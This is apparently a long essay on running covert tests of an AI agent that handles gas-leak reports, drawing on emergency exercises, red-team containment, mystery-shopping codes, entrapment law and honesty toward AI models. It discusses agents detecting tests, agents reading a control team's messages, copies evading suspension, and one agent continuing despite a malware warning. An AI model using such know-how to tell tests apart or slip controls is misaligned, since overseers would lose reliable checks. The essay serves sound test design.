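FEMA's templates for exercise plans use two markers. Players begin and end every exercise message with "this is an exercise". If someone really gets hurt, they say "real-world emergency". British soldiers say "no duff" for the same purpose. The exercise marker and the emergency marker rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways.

| | "This is an exercise" | "Real-world emergency" |
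|---|---|---|
| What it marks | False messages | Real messages |
| What listeners assume without it | The event is real | The event is part of the exercise |
| If a speaker forgets it | A false event may set off a real response | A casualty may get no help |
| If a speaker uses it wrongly | Responders may ignore a real alarm | Responders may rush to a false one |
| Who can understand it | Anyone | People who know that an exercise is under way |

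Forgetting to say "exercise" usually leads to an unnecessary response, but forgetting to say "real-world emergency" can leave an injured person on the ground among people acting injured. "Real-world emergency" therefore has to be rare and easy to say, and scripts must not use it for realism. Hawaii's recording broke this rule by including "this is not a drill", so the listener heard markers for both an exercise and a real emergency.

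Frequent exercises can make people doubt real alarms. *Simulation safety first* (Raemer, Hannenberg and Mullen, 2018) describes an obstetrician, also the director of a simulation centre, who called a colleague for help with two patients who had rare emergencies. The colleague came only reluctantly because she thought it was a simulation. No exercise was under way, but the caller's job was enough to raise the doubt. The paper also reports the opposite error. During a simulation, a participant phoned the hospital operator about a cardiac arrest and invented a room number in another building, which took hours to sort out.

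A stop word does a third job, halting the exercise. Under the Energy Department's *Rule of Engagement*, the call "exercise freeze" goes out over every radio network in use. All players stop where they are, put down their weapons and wait until the test director or a designated representative gives the order "RESUME EXERCISE". A stop word is safer than a marker that requires a judgement, because a guard who is unsure whether something real has happened can stop everyone first and find out afterwards. The freeze fails if somebody is out of radio contact or has never learned the word.

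In a covert test, most people don't know the code phrases. "Exercise freeze" would puzzle the gas company's engineer, and "real-world emergency" would add nothing, since the engineer already believes the leak is real. The control team needs a message that persuades someone to stop responding to an emergency. Someone could misuse such a message to stop a real response, and a vague one could do so by accident. An engineer who hears "the leak is a test" while two reports are open might abandon the real one.

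The stop message should therefore identify the false report by its address and time of arrival, and the engineer should be able to check that the message is genuine. The company could keep a sealed code permanently at the duty desk for use in any test, and teach engineers to call a fixed number before they stand down. Because these arrangements are always in place, they don't reveal when a test is under way.

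The agent itself should not have a stop word. If a phrase could make the agent drop a leak report, any outsider who learned it could suppress real reports. The control team should stop the agent by suspending its accounts, which does not depend on how the agent interprets a message.

### A plan for the forged leak

Suppose the company wants to know whether the agent pages the duty engineer within two minutes with the correct address, and whether the engineer answers and starts the proper checks. Neither the agent nor the engineer is told about the test. The fire service and the provider's safeguards are not being tested, so people there can know about it. The observation ends when the engineer asks for a crew, because the company does not need to see the crew travel to the site.

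The director of operations and the manager responsible for gas safety sign a written authority for the test. The document lists the agent, the address, the permitted false message, when the test may take place and who can stop it. The provider, the contractor and the fire service each confirm their own part in writing, because the company cannot give permission on their behalf. The control team has four members: a leader, a deputy, someone who watches the agent's logs, and someone who only answers the telephone.

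The company uses an empty building it owns as the test address, with the gas shut off in the street, so a real leak there during the test is very unlikely. The agent might find the shut-off in the company's records and doubt the report, which would spoil the result, but a real leak at the test address would be far worse. The phone number given for the resident rings at the control team's desk.

The team then lists every escalation path it can think of and gives each one a block and a person responsible for it.

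| Escalation path | Block | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent contacts an outsider | Mail and telephone systems hold anything that mentions the test address | Log watcher |
| Engineer sends a crew or shuts off gas | A trusted agent at the duty desk must release both | Duty-desk supervisor |
| Someone calls the fire service | A trusted agent at the emergency call centre checks calls about the test address | Call-centre supervisor |
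| Provider suspects misuse | A named contact has the account name and the time of the test | Provider's contact |
| Contractor's crew or software reads the work order | The contractor holds new orders for that address | Contractor's manager |
| Staff begin a report to the regulator | The person who files such reports checks the register first | Compliance officer |

Every block could also stop a real response, so the plan has to specify what happens when a block fails. If the call-centre supervisor rings the control team and nobody answers within one minute, the fire engine goes. The duty-desk supervisor follows the same rule. A mistake then causes an unnecessary journey rather than leaving a real leak unattended. The blocks apply only to the test address, because a general hold on the agent's messages to the fire service could stop reports of real emergencies elsewhere in town.

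The company does not start, or starts again another day, if any of these conditions holds:

- A real leak is open, or one closed within the past hour.
- The second engineer or the second crew is not available.
- A trusted agent is absent and has no deputy on the shift.
- The weather is cold enough for a loss of heating to endanger people.
- The fire service is holding an exercise of its own or dealing with a major incident.
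- The agent's logs are delayed or incomplete.

The leader stops the test if a real leak report arrives that the second engineer cannot take, if anyone outside the plan receives the false report, or if the control team can no longer see what the agent is doing. The leader does not need to be certain that one of these has happened. As at the nuclear sites, any member of the team or any trusted agent can also call a stop. The engineer cannot, because they do not know a test is under way.

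The email goes out at ten o'clock on a weekday morning, and the test and the blocks both end at half past ten, whatever has happened. A first test at three in the morning would reveal more about the pager, but fewer people would be awake to correct a mistake. The blocks expire automatically because a forgotten flag in the call centre's computer could delay a fire engine to that building a year later, when people are living in it. The European Commission similarly requires testers at banks to use tools with "date kill switches", so that the tools stop working even if somebody forgets them.

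Whether the time runs out or somebody calls a stop, the team follows the same steps:

1. The log watcher suspends the agent's accounts, and a clerk takes over the inbox so that real reports still reach someone.
2. The leader calls the engineer, identifies the false report and gives the code. The engineer calls back to check.
3. The deputy calls the duty desk and the call centre, which confirm that nobody is on the way.
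4. The telephone operator sends a correction, written before the test, to every recipient in the agent's outgoing log.
5. The leader restores the agent's accounts only after each recipient has confirmed and the false report is gone.

The first step shows a limit of the freeze used at nuclear sites. Players with harmless weapons can stand still for an hour, but a maintenance inbox can't be left unattended that long, so the company needs someone ready to do the agent's work by hand.

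Before the test, the team counts the false messages so that it can check afterwards that none are left behind. Raemer and colleagues recommend counting simulated drugs and labelling them conspicuously, but a covert test cannot use conspicuous labels while it is running. The team can instead invent an unusual surname for the resident and search for it afterwards in the inbox, the work orders, the agent's memory, the sent mail and the contractor's system. Someone other than the person who wrote the email repeats the search a week later.

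Leftover test material can also help real attackers get into computer networks. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team that, after its phishing emails failed, found a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a server. It was left over from an earlier programme in which outsiders reported security flaws. The team used it to get in and immediately told its trusted agents, but a criminal could have found it too. Backups can also hold test material, and the European Commission requires procedures for restoring any that may contain testers' tools. If the gas company restores last month's copy of the agent's memory, the false leak may come back with it.

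The leader tells the engineer about the test the same morning, before anyone else in the company hears of it. Banks do this more slowly but more thoroughly. Their defenders learn of the test after the attack phase ends, write their own account, and replay the events with the attackers within ten weeks. The gas company's replay could take an hour and should include the call-centre supervisor. If an outsider received the false report despite the blocks, the company tells them about the test that day, so they don't have to wait as the Philadelphia police did.

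### Where an AI agent does not fit

The ECB requires testers and the control team to meet at least weekly and recommends daily meetings, which suits attackers who spend months on a network. An agent can read an email, page an engineer, open a work order and write to a landlord within seconds, so a person watching its log will usually see a message only after it has been sent. Blocks on the agent therefore have to be in place before the test and work automatically. The control team can still stop the people who receive the messages from responding, because events take minutes again once a person has been paged.

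The agent may also run in many copies. If one copy handles the inbox and another handles the work orders, suspending the first doesn't stop the second from acting on what it has already received. Stop words work among people because each player is one person who hears the word once. For an agent, the control team has to list every account and scheduled task the copies use, then check after a stop that all of them are idle. The leftover accounts in UK AISI's tests show why this check is needed.

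The replay is meant to help a bank's defenders remember the test well. But if an agent with a lasting memory stores both the false leak and the explanation that it was a test, it may become suspicious of the next real report. The company can restore the memory to its state before the email, but a full restoration would also erase what the agent learned from real mail during that half hour. Someone therefore has to give the real items back to it or remove only the false ones, which is harder to verify.

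Other AI agents are the least familiar problem. The contractor may use one that reads work orders, books a crew and asks a supplier's agent for parts. A trusted agent on the contractor's staff can keep the test secret, but that does not stop the software from passing the report on. The escalation list has to include every system along the chain that reads the message automatically. If the company cannot find out where the chain ends, it should keep the work order inside its own system, even though the test then shows less.

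The agent may also learn about the test from the control team. In the SILENTSHIELD assessment, staff discussed their investigation through accounts that the red team had compromised, so the red team could follow it. The gas company's agent could read the control team's messages without breaking in. The control team should plan by telephone, on paper or on accounts that the agent cannot reach, and use a code name, as banks do.

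### How much of this is convention

Most of these safeguards are based on experience and common sense, and few measurements support them. The ECB bases its advice on "best practices, knowledge and experience from numerous previous tests", but its guidance gives no figures for how often control teams had to intervene or did so too late. SILENTSHIELD also provides little evidence about containment, because the defenders did not detect the red team during the covert phase and, by the fifth month, had not asked the testers about a single event. Nothing escalated, so nobody had to contain anything, and a test like this can look safe even if its safeguards were never needed.

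Hospitals have published more, though the research remains thin. Brazil and coauthors found few detailed studies of the risks of simulations on working wards, and Raemer and coauthors learned much of what they know from colleagues' stories. *Addressing under-appreciated risk in healthcare simulation* (2026) cites a review that found a lack of systematic risk assessment. Practice is also uneven. In *Uncovering success stories*, a study of Canadian emergency departments, most participants had no-go criteria, but only three used a formal checklist before each session.

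Croft and colleagues compared a standard crowding score on days when the St. Louis department held its simulation and days when it cancelled. Eight hours before the planned start, the average score was 161 on cancelled days and 121 on days when the simulation went ahead, a statistically significant difference. One and two hours before the start, the difference was no longer significant. The study covers 16 sessions. Crowding was one of the reasons to cancel, so some link was to be expected. The result may help organisers cancel earlier, but it cannot show whether cancelling protected patients, because nobody ran simulations on the days that the criteria ruled out.

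Safety engineers rank protective measures by how much they depend on people. Removing a danger ranks highest, and rules and training rank near the bottom. The literature review *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation* applies this ranking to simulations, classifying no-go rules as removing a danger and a general safety policy as an administrative measure. By the same standard, the empty building with its gas shut off is the strongest part of the gas company's plan because it protects people even if everyone forgets their instructions. The trusted agents and the code are weaker because they depend on people being awake, informed and reachable.

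The company could gather some evidence itself by rehearsing the stop procedure openly, with everyone informed and no false leak in the live inbox. It would learn how long each call takes and whether any telephone numbers are wrong. But five faultless rehearsals would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 45%, and it would take 59 in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%. The company could rehearse that often, but it would never send its own engineers 59 false leaks. Financial authorities could pool their records to get a larger sample, because a test manager follows every compulsory test of a bank and would know when a control team had to step in.

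## Codes and law on deceiving the people, and the models, under test

The gas company's plan may avoid calling out a fire engine, but the company still has to lie to its engineer and to the agent. Market researchers, doctors and police forces have argued for decades about when a tester may deceive people, and a few of their disputes ended in court. Nobody wrote the resulting rules for AI agents, but some of them apply surprisingly well.

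### What shop staff learn beforehand

Mystery shoppers pose as customers and report on the service they get. MSPA Americas, the industry's trade association, says in its *Quick Reference Guide* (2020) that one mystery-shopping company may arrange 5,000 or more visits a month for a single client. Companies use many different shoppers, partly so that staff don't learn to recognise them.

The Market Research Society (MRS) in Britain and ESOMAR, an international association, both publish detailed rules for professional researchers on mystery shopping. Both accept that asking staff for consent during a visit would spoil the test, so they require the employer to inform staff well in advance. Under MRS's *Guidelines for Mystery Shopping Research* (2011), employees must know that checks may happen and what the employer will do with the results, but not when a check will happen or what kind of shopper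 will come. ESOMAR's *Mystery Shopping Studies* (2005) sets similar rules, with some differences.

| Matter | MRS | ESOMAR |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the client's own staff | Required | Required, also to any works council |
| Discipline based on the results | Discouraged; the employer must disclose any link to employment terms | Forbidden, as is any other disadvantage to individuals |
| Staff time | Short visits; consider compensation for lost commission | Short visits; cancel any booking quickly afterwards |
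| Recordings | Only of staff who were told | Staff must be told; clients see them only with the staff's consent |
| Competitors' staff, whom nobody can warn | No recording or identification | Only if the visit causes no substantial disadvantage |

MRS's *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023) keeps the rule on recordings. MSPA Americas' *Code of Ethics*, the trade association's public page, is much vaguer and commits members to consistent standards and obeying the law. Chamberlain reported that, soon after the association was founded, its first president, Mark Michelson, wanted to keep service checks separate from investigations of employees' honesty, which he thought sometimes required a licensed private investigator. Michelson said that many clients used the reports for training, "not as evidence to fire employees".

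ESOMAR's ban on discipline seems the better rule for a covert test of an AI agent. An engineer who misses one page may have a faulty pager or have been up all night with a real leak, and a single test cannot distinguish these from carelessness. A promise not to punish anyone also makes it easier for the engineer to explain honestly what happened. The company should make that promise before the test, when it does not yet know who will look bad.

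The agent doesn't need such a promise, because the company tests it in order to change it if it fails. But a single failure is a poor sample of an agent's behaviour, just as it is of an engineer's.

MRS also advises keeping the story simple and preparing the shopper for follow-up questions. Overly sophisticated scenarios lead staff to guess that the customer is not real. For the gas company, this means sending a short email about a smell in the stairwell and having someone ready to reply if the agent asks which floor.

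Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sends people posing as customers to firms and records the conversations. FCA's *SUP 2.4 'Mystery shopping'* explains that the regulator does this because it is very difficult to establish afterwards what a firm told a genuine customer. This reason for covert testing is weaker for an AI agent because its logs usually show what it told real customers.

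### Patients who were not ill

Doctors have objected to mystery shopping more strongly than shopkeepers have. In 2007 the delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) asked its ethics council to study "secret shopper patients", people who pretend to be ill to assess a doctor or a clinic. The council supported the practice, with conditions. According to CBS News' *Hospitals Turn To Spying On Doctors*, fake patients were not to interfere with the treatment of real ones, doctors were to know that such patients might come, and nobody was to use bad reviews as punishment. O'Reilly (2008), in *AMA meeting*, reported that the council also wanted the doctors' approval.

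These conditions, which resemble the market researchers' rules, did not persuade the delegates. In November 2008 a large majority objected that the practice was inherently deceptive and misused scarce care. The council withdrew its report the following year and said it would issue no opinion for the time being, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *In Defense of Medical Practice Mystery Shopping* (2010), so the AMA neither approved nor banned the practice.

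The most serious objection came from emergency medicine. Richard Frederick, a doctor at the University of Illinois, wrote that sham patients had gone to overcrowded emergency rooms claiming to have chest pain. He asked how a hospital could defend this to someone who came to harm while "waiting his turn behind the person who is only pretending to be sick". Telling the doctors in advance would not meet his objection, because the person at risk is another patient. The gas company's second crew is there to address the same problem.

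Brooke Billingsley, vice-president of a company that supplies undercover patients, told CBS News that it sometimes sent emergency rooms someone with a real medical problem, such as symptoms of pneumonia. The hospital then spends its time on a person who needs care. But the company did not always avoid wasting hospital time and resources, since it also employed a woman who exaggerated minor back pain and had an MRI scan.

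James Loden, an eye surgeon who paid for such tests of his own clinics, rejected the charge of spying. He learned that he regularly left the examining room without asking whether his patients had any questions. Covert tests can reveal this kind of habit, which Loden apparently hadn't noticed himself. Frederick's objection hardly applies here, because the test concerned Loden's own practice and endangered nobody.

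In 2011 the US Department of Health and Human Services planned a much larger study, according to California Healthline's *Obama Administration Shelves Plan for Covert Primary Care Survey*. Callers would pose as new patients and try to get appointments with 4,185 primary care doctors in nine states. Each office would receive one call from a supposed patient with private insurance and another from one in a public programme, to show whether doctors turned publicly insured patients away.

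The design included a way to check how much the deception added. Fiegl (2011), in *Why HHS abandoned "mystery shopper" study*, reports that 465 practices would have received a third call, in which the caller disclosed the study and asked openly about new patients and waiting times. These answers could then have been compared with the covert ones. The budget was $347,000 for about 8,800 calls, or roughly $39 per call.

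One of the scripts was meant to measure access to routine care but described an emergency. The caller would report a two-week cough, fever, shortness of breath and blood in the mucus. Glen Stream, president-elect of the American Academy of Family Physicians, pointed out that office staff would probably send such a person to urgent care instead of offering an appointment. The gas company could make the reverse mistake by writing a leak report so mild that booking an inspection for next week would be reasonable.

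The department had published its plan on 28 April, but few people noticed until *The New York Times* put it on the front page on 27 June. Members of Congress accused the government of spying on doctors, and the department dropped the study the next day, saying it was responding to public comments, not political pressure. The government had lost some trust before anyone made a call. An announcement does little good if most of the affected people never see it, and engineers will probably take covert tests worse if they read about them in a newspaper than if they hear about them from their manager.

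Karin Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, defended such studies in Penn Medicine's *Mystery shopper studies*. She compared the concealment to a drug trial in which neither doctors nor patients know who receives which drug. The comparison is only partly right, because patients in a drug trial have agreed not to know, but it explains why the method survived. In 2024 CMS, the US agency that oversees public health insurance, issued the rule *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance Program Managed Care Access, Finance, and Quality*. It requires states to commission yearly secret-shopper surveys of appointment waiting times, starting with the first insurance period beginning on or after 9 July 2028, according to Hogan Lovells' *CMS finalizes new standards and reporting obligations affecting Medicaid and CHIP*.

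### Tests of honesty

Police forces use covert tests for the purpose Michelson wanted to keep separate. An integrity test gives an official a staged chance to break the rules, for example by pocketing money. In 1973 the New York City police had people hand supposedly lost wallets containing cash to 51 randomly chosen officers. Fifteen officers kept the money (29%, 95% confidence interval roughly 18% to 44%).

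That was a random test. Its testers choose officers without regard to suspicion, so it can estimate how common a fault is. A targeted test is aimed at someone who is already the subject of a complaint or other evidence. The Australian criminologists Tim Prenzler and Carol Ronken reported on 90 targeted tests by the police in New South Wales. Officers failed about 37% of them and passed 27%, while about a quarter were abandoned or ended without a clear result. These figures don't show that police there were more corrupt than in New York, because the testers had picked officers they already distrusted.

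Governments differ on who may order such a test:

- In New South Wales, the law lets the police commissioner authorise tests of a particular officer or a whole class of officers.
- Australia's federal law of 2012 allows only targeted tests, and somebody must first suspect an offence.
- In Hungary, a special protective service tests police and many other officials, and a prosecutor has to approve each test.
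- Moldova's law of 2013 let its anti-corruption agency test officials without any prior suspicion. The country's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law in 2015, and parliament revised it the next year to require a judge's authorisation.

The case for approval by someone outside the testing unit is stronger when failing the test could do the person more harm. The gas company's test threatens nobody's career if the company keeps its promise, so requiring a judge's approval would be excessive. Even so, the manager who authorises it should not be the person who wrote the email and wants it to work.

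Random and targeted tests work differently for AI agents than for police officers. Officers differ in character, but an operator may run a thousand copies of one model with the same instructions, so the operator learns little by choosing a copy at random. It should instead choose the situation at random, from the kinds of mail the inbox receives. A targeted test makes sense when the logs give reason to suspect a specific fault, such as closing reports written in poor English. The operator should not then quote the failure rate as if it applied to all mail.

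### An opportunity or a push

Entrapment means that the authorities induce someone to commit a crime and then prosecute them for it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court considered how long the government may try to persuade one man to break the law. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had ordered two magazines with photographs of naked boys, which federal law then allowed. After Congress changed the law, federal agents wrote to him for 26 months, posing as various organisations and a pen pal. Some of the letters presented buying such material as a stand against censorship. He eventually ordered an illegal magazine, and the agents arrested him.

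The court overturned Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four. The government had to prove that he was inclined to commit the crime before its agents first approached him. After two years of letters from them, it could no longer distinguish his own inclination from one the letters had produced.

In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two plain-clothes officers asked a suspected small-time dealer for heroin. He could not supply it and eventually took them to Francisco Teixeira de Castro, who had no criminal record and whom the police had no reason to suspect. Teixeira de Castro fetched the drug from someone else's home, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights held that he never had a fair trial, because the officers had incited the offence instead of investigating passively.

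Britain's House of Lords decided two drug cases together in *R v Looseley* (2001). In one, an undercover officer was given a man's number in a pub, phoned him and asked for heroin, and the man readily sold him some. The Lords let that conviction stand. In the other, officers supplied a man with cheap cigarettes and repeatedly asked him for heroin. He said he wasn't into it but eventually obtained some. The Lords held that the trial judge was entitled to stop that prosecution. Lord Nicholls suggested asking whether the police had done no more than offer an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit the crime.

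American courts look mainly at the suspect's state of mind before the test, while European and British courts look more at what the police did. Both approaches give test designers nearly the same rule, which is to offer an ordinary opportunity without pressing the subject to take it. An officer who is handed a wallet full of cash faces a temptation that occurs in normal police work. If a colleague then spends a week urging the officer to keep it, the test measures how persuasive the colleague is.

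### Why pressure spoils a test of an agent

Nobody will prosecute the gas company's agent, and it is doubtful that anyone can treat it unfairly, but there is also a reason for the rule that applies to software as much as to people. A failed test is good evidence of carelessness only if a careless agent is much more likely to fail it than a careful one. Almost any agent will fail under enough pressure, so failing then is not good evidence of carelessness.

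Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is careless. In an ordinary test, a careful agent fails 2% of the time and a careless one 40%. Under heavy pressure the rates rise to 90% and 98%. Bayes' rule, which combines a prior estimate with new evidence, then gives these results:

| Test | Chance that the agent is careless if it fails | If it passes |
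|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opportunity | 69% | 6% |
| Heavy pressure | 11% | 2% |

A failure in the ordinary test raises the estimate from 10% to 69%, but a failure under pressure barely changes it. A pass under heavy pressure, however, is better evidence of care than a pass in the ordinary test. Tests under pressure are therefore worth running, as long as the operator treats a pass as reassuring and does not treat a failure as proof of a bad agent.

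What counts as ordinary depends on where the agent works. A drug dealer rarely meets a buyer who hands out cheap cigarettes for weeks, but a public inbox may well receive ten messages from a stranger who wants a report closed. An agent that gives in to the tenth has a real weakness, even though a similar police campaign against a person might be entrapment. The GAO's investigators were right to persist with the chatbots because a real attacker would have persisted too. The gas company should base the pressure in its test on what outsiders can do, and leave out forged orders from its director unless an outsider could forge them.

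Testers can also put pressure on an agent by accident. For example, mistakes in the UK AISI's prompts made some tasks look impossible to complete within the rules. Testers should therefore check that the agent has an acceptable option before they blame it for behaving badly.

In Jacobson's case, the Supreme Court could only guess what he would have done if the letters had never come. With an AI agent, the operator can check by running a copy without the inducement. If the copy still closes leak reports unread, the fault existed before the test.

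### People who never agreed

Bystanders have no contract with the tester and usually don't know about the test. Two academic studies that became public in 2021 upset such bystanders, although the researchers in both had consulted an ethics board.

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, by offering small repairs that looked helpful. They sent a few of these "hypocrite commits", as they called them, to Linux's maintainers under false names. By their own account, they pointed out each flaw as soon as a maintainer approved the change, so no flawed code entered Linux.

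The maintainers found out and were furious, partly because many of them review such changes as volunteers. In April 2021, after another member of the same research group sent in poor-quality repairs, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred contributions from the whole university. Volunteers then had to re-examine 435 earlier contributions from the university, most of which were sound. The study therefore took up far more reviewing time than the handful of false repairs had. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

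Later that year, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities emailed a large number of websites under invented identities, asking how they handled people's requests to see their personal data. Many of the emails ended by asking for a reply within 45 days and citing a section of California law. The researchers meant this as a routine question, but people who ran small personal sites read it as the first step towards a lawsuit, and some consulted lawyers. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, stopped it in December, apologised and promised to delete the replies.

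Both universities' ethics boards had concluded that the work was not research on human subjects. This was defensible in a narrow sense, because one study examined how a software project reviews code and the other how websites apply a law. But the boards had considered only the subject of the research and missed the problem, which was its effect on people. A board could overlook the people affected by a covert test of an AI agent even more easily, because the subject is plainly a program, even though its messages may go to a contractor, a landlord and a frightened neighbour.

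The US rules on waiving consent in research on people are a better starting point. A board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also explain the study to those people afterwards. The gas company could apply these conditions to everyone its false report might reach, whether or not they legally count as subjects.

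Most of the harm in the Princeton and Radboud study came from one sentence in the emails, which stated a legal deadline. The deadline made replies more likely, but it also led people to spend money. Before a test, someone who didn't write the message should read it as its most anxious recipient would.

### What developers tell the model

An AI agent has no works council to represent it, and the closest thing to advance notice is the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have and is used in training. Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with Claude but must weigh this against other needs, including testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be "dangerous or infeasible to test for real". It hopes at least to find ways for Claude to trust it when it counts. Anthropic also asks Claude to behave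 the same way whether or not it is being tested, and to be careful about concluding that a situation is unreal.

This is close to what MRS requires of an employer. Claude can learn that tests happen and roughly why, but not when. But Anthropic's promise of honesty is much weaker than its notice of testing, because Anthropic does not specify which of its statements Claude can rely on.

Lukas Finnveden tried to fill that gap in August 2025. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, he starts from the possibility that people will accidentally create AI systems whose goals conflict with their own. The two sides might still make deals in which, for example, a system reveals its real goals in return for some benefit. Such a deal requires the system to trust people, and it has little reason to, because they control so much of what it sees. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible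 communication with AI systems*, which builds on his proposal, adds that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, so a system that receives a generous offer may reasonably suspect that it is another test.

Finnveden's remedy is for a company to reserve a phrase that it uses only in true statements to the model, including during tests and training, when its other statements may be false.

There is a case for such a commitment even if AI systems have no interests that lying could harm. Operators sometimes need an agent to believe something unlikely but true. Mythos 5 carried on when a real member of the public warned that its code was malware. A statement the model had good reason to trust might have stopped it, though nobody has shown this. Each false scenario a model learns about also gives it another reason to treat the next strange event as fiction.

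People who test models need to deceive them for the same reason that mystery shoppers need to deceive staff. Some situations, such as a gas leak in a stairwell, are also too dangerous to create for real just to see whether an agent pages the engineer. A developer that promised never to deceive its models would have to give up most tests of how they behave in an emergency or when they think nobody is watching. It would then deploy them knowing less about what they do, which seems worse for the public and possibly for the models.

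The reserved phrase is meant to allow both, since it limits lying where it is used and permits it elsewhere. For the phrase to work, outsiders must be unable to use it, or the first fraudster to learn it could make any lie credible. A stop word has the same weakness, and the remedy is similar. The agent should recognise the phrase only when it arrives through a channel that the company controls. The model also has to know about the promise and have some evidence that the company keeps it. Everyone in the company has to obey the rule, including a tester who has found that the phrase would make a scenario more convincing.

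If the company attached the phrase to every real emergency, an agent could infer that an emergency without it was a test, so the company has to leave most real events unmarked. It also must not use the phrase to answer "is this a test?" only when the answer is no, because withholding the phrase would then reveal a test. It can keep the phrase for rare matters that tests do not need to imitate, such as an offer of a deal or an order to stop because people are getting hurt.

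Finnveden discusses another compromise in *Being honest with AIs*, in which a company would tell a model that some of what it had seen on certain subjects was false or misleading, without saying which parts. He would no longer call this deception, and he thinks the model's remaining uncertainty would preserve most of the benefit of lying. That is plausible where the company wants the model to be unsure of something. The compromise helps less in a test that depends on the model believing one particular story, because an agent with doubts may decide that the leak report is probably false.

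A promise also needs something to back it. One reader of *Being honest with AIs* on the forum LessWrong compared an unbacked promise to lending a friend a million dollars on good faith, and argued that high stakes require a contract with real penalties. An AI system cannot sue, so at present the penalty for breaking a promise would be mainly to the company's reputation. That could be enough for small promises, but it seems less likely to hold a company to a very expensive one, and a capable model might reach the same conclusion.

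The gas company did not build the model and cannot make promises on the provider's behalf, but it can follow the market researchers' rule with little effort. The agent's instructions could include a permanent notice that the company sometimes tests this inbox, that it will not reveal which reports are tests, and that the agent must treat every report as real. If the agent asks its supervisors whether a leak is real, they can point to the notice without lying, provided they give the same answer when the leak is real.

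## Field trials: what surprise reveals and what it costs in trust

With a permanent notice, people know that tests happen but not when. Keeping the dates secret is useful only if people behave differently when they know a test is coming, and it may reduce their trust. Researchers have studied both effects, sometimes in randomised trials. Their subjects were mostly doctors, nurses, office workers and baggage screeners, not people who supervise AI agents, so applying the results to the gas company's engineers takes some inference.

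### Inspectors who came three months early

Accreditors check hospitals against written standards and usually announce their visits six to twelve months ahead. Critics suspect that hospitals make themselves look better than usual for these visits. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, tested this suspicion in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. They gave every hospital a date, and all of them expected the inspection just before it. Inspectors visited eleven hospitals, chosen at random, at the expected time and the other twelve about three months early.

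The inspectors rated hospital departments on 113 indicators and produced 16,202 usable ratings. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of ratings at surprise visits and 96.5% at announced ones. The researchers had expected surprise visits to double the share of failures from 5% to 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.5 percentage points worse at surprise visits to 1.3 points better, so a doubling is very unlikely, but a small effect is still possible.

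The trial's 16,202 ratings gave less precise results than the same number of independent ratings would have, because ratings from the same hospital tend to be similar. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 when ratings from the same hospital are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The researchers planned for 0.01 and found 0.11. With an average of 704 ratings per hospital, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 703 × 0.11, or about 78. The trial therefore had roughly as much information as 200 independent ratings, a tenth of what the researchers had planned for.

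A bigger problem is that the hospitals took part on condition that the findings stayed unpublished and did not affect their accreditation, so those that knew the date had little reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some managers may have chosen not to, in which case the trial compared unprepared hospitals with other unprepared hospitals.

### Where notice made a difference

Hospitals prepare when accreditation is at stake. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed one hospital through a full accreditation cycle. Its scores rose steeply before the inspection, dropped immediately afterwards and then levelled off. One hospital is limited evidence, but an Australian pilot of short-notice inspections also supports this, indicating that more organisations would fail to reach the accreditation threshold than at their previous inspection.

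Polluters also seem to respond to a known schedule. Many American air-quality monitors measured fine particles only every sixth day, on dates published in advance. The economist Eric Zou used satellite data from across the country over many years and found that particle pollution averaged about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days.

The largest differences come from studies that concealed the observer as well as the date. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a review of research on primary care in poorer countries, describes three studies that tried to measure how much health workers improve when openly watched. One compared open observation with visits by actors posing as patients (standardised patients). Health workers scored higher when openly observed, by a median of 16.4 percentage points across the quality indicators,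 with a range from 1.7 points lower to 61.1 points higher. Another study questioned patients as they left the clinic and found that care improved by 13 points once the research team had arrived. The third found a negligible effect, but it relied on medical records that were not very accurate.

Even a surprise inspection can change behaviour once the inspectors are in the building. The Joint Commission, the main American accreditor, stopped announcing its visits in 2006. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. About 7.0% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of the others. The researchers thought changes in practice under observation "may meaningfully affect patient mortality",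 as quoted in Credentialing Resource Center's *Heard this week* (2017). The difference is small, but it is hard to explain by preparation because the hospitals had not chosen the week.

These findings are compatible with the Danish trial. Ehlers and colleagues concealed only the date, and staff in both groups could see the inspectors at work, whereas the actors concealed the observation itself. The Danish hospitals also had little to gain from preparing, while an American city that breaches a federal air-quality limit faces costly consequences. And with 96% compliance, there were few failures for unannounced inspections to find.

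Other countries adopted surprise inspections despite the Danish result. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, Australia ran another trial in 2017 and then made short-notice inspections compulsory for all its hospitals. One argument for such inspections is that they keep hospitals ready all year, an effect the Danish trial did not examine.

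Whether the gas company should announce a test depends on what people could change once they had notice. An engineer who expects a test tonight can sleep next to the pager, so a test of the pager response has to be a surprise. Staying alert for one night won't hide a wrong telephone number in the escalation policy, so the company can check the policy openly. If the notice prompts someone to correct the number before the check, the company benefits.

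### Actors whom doctors recognised

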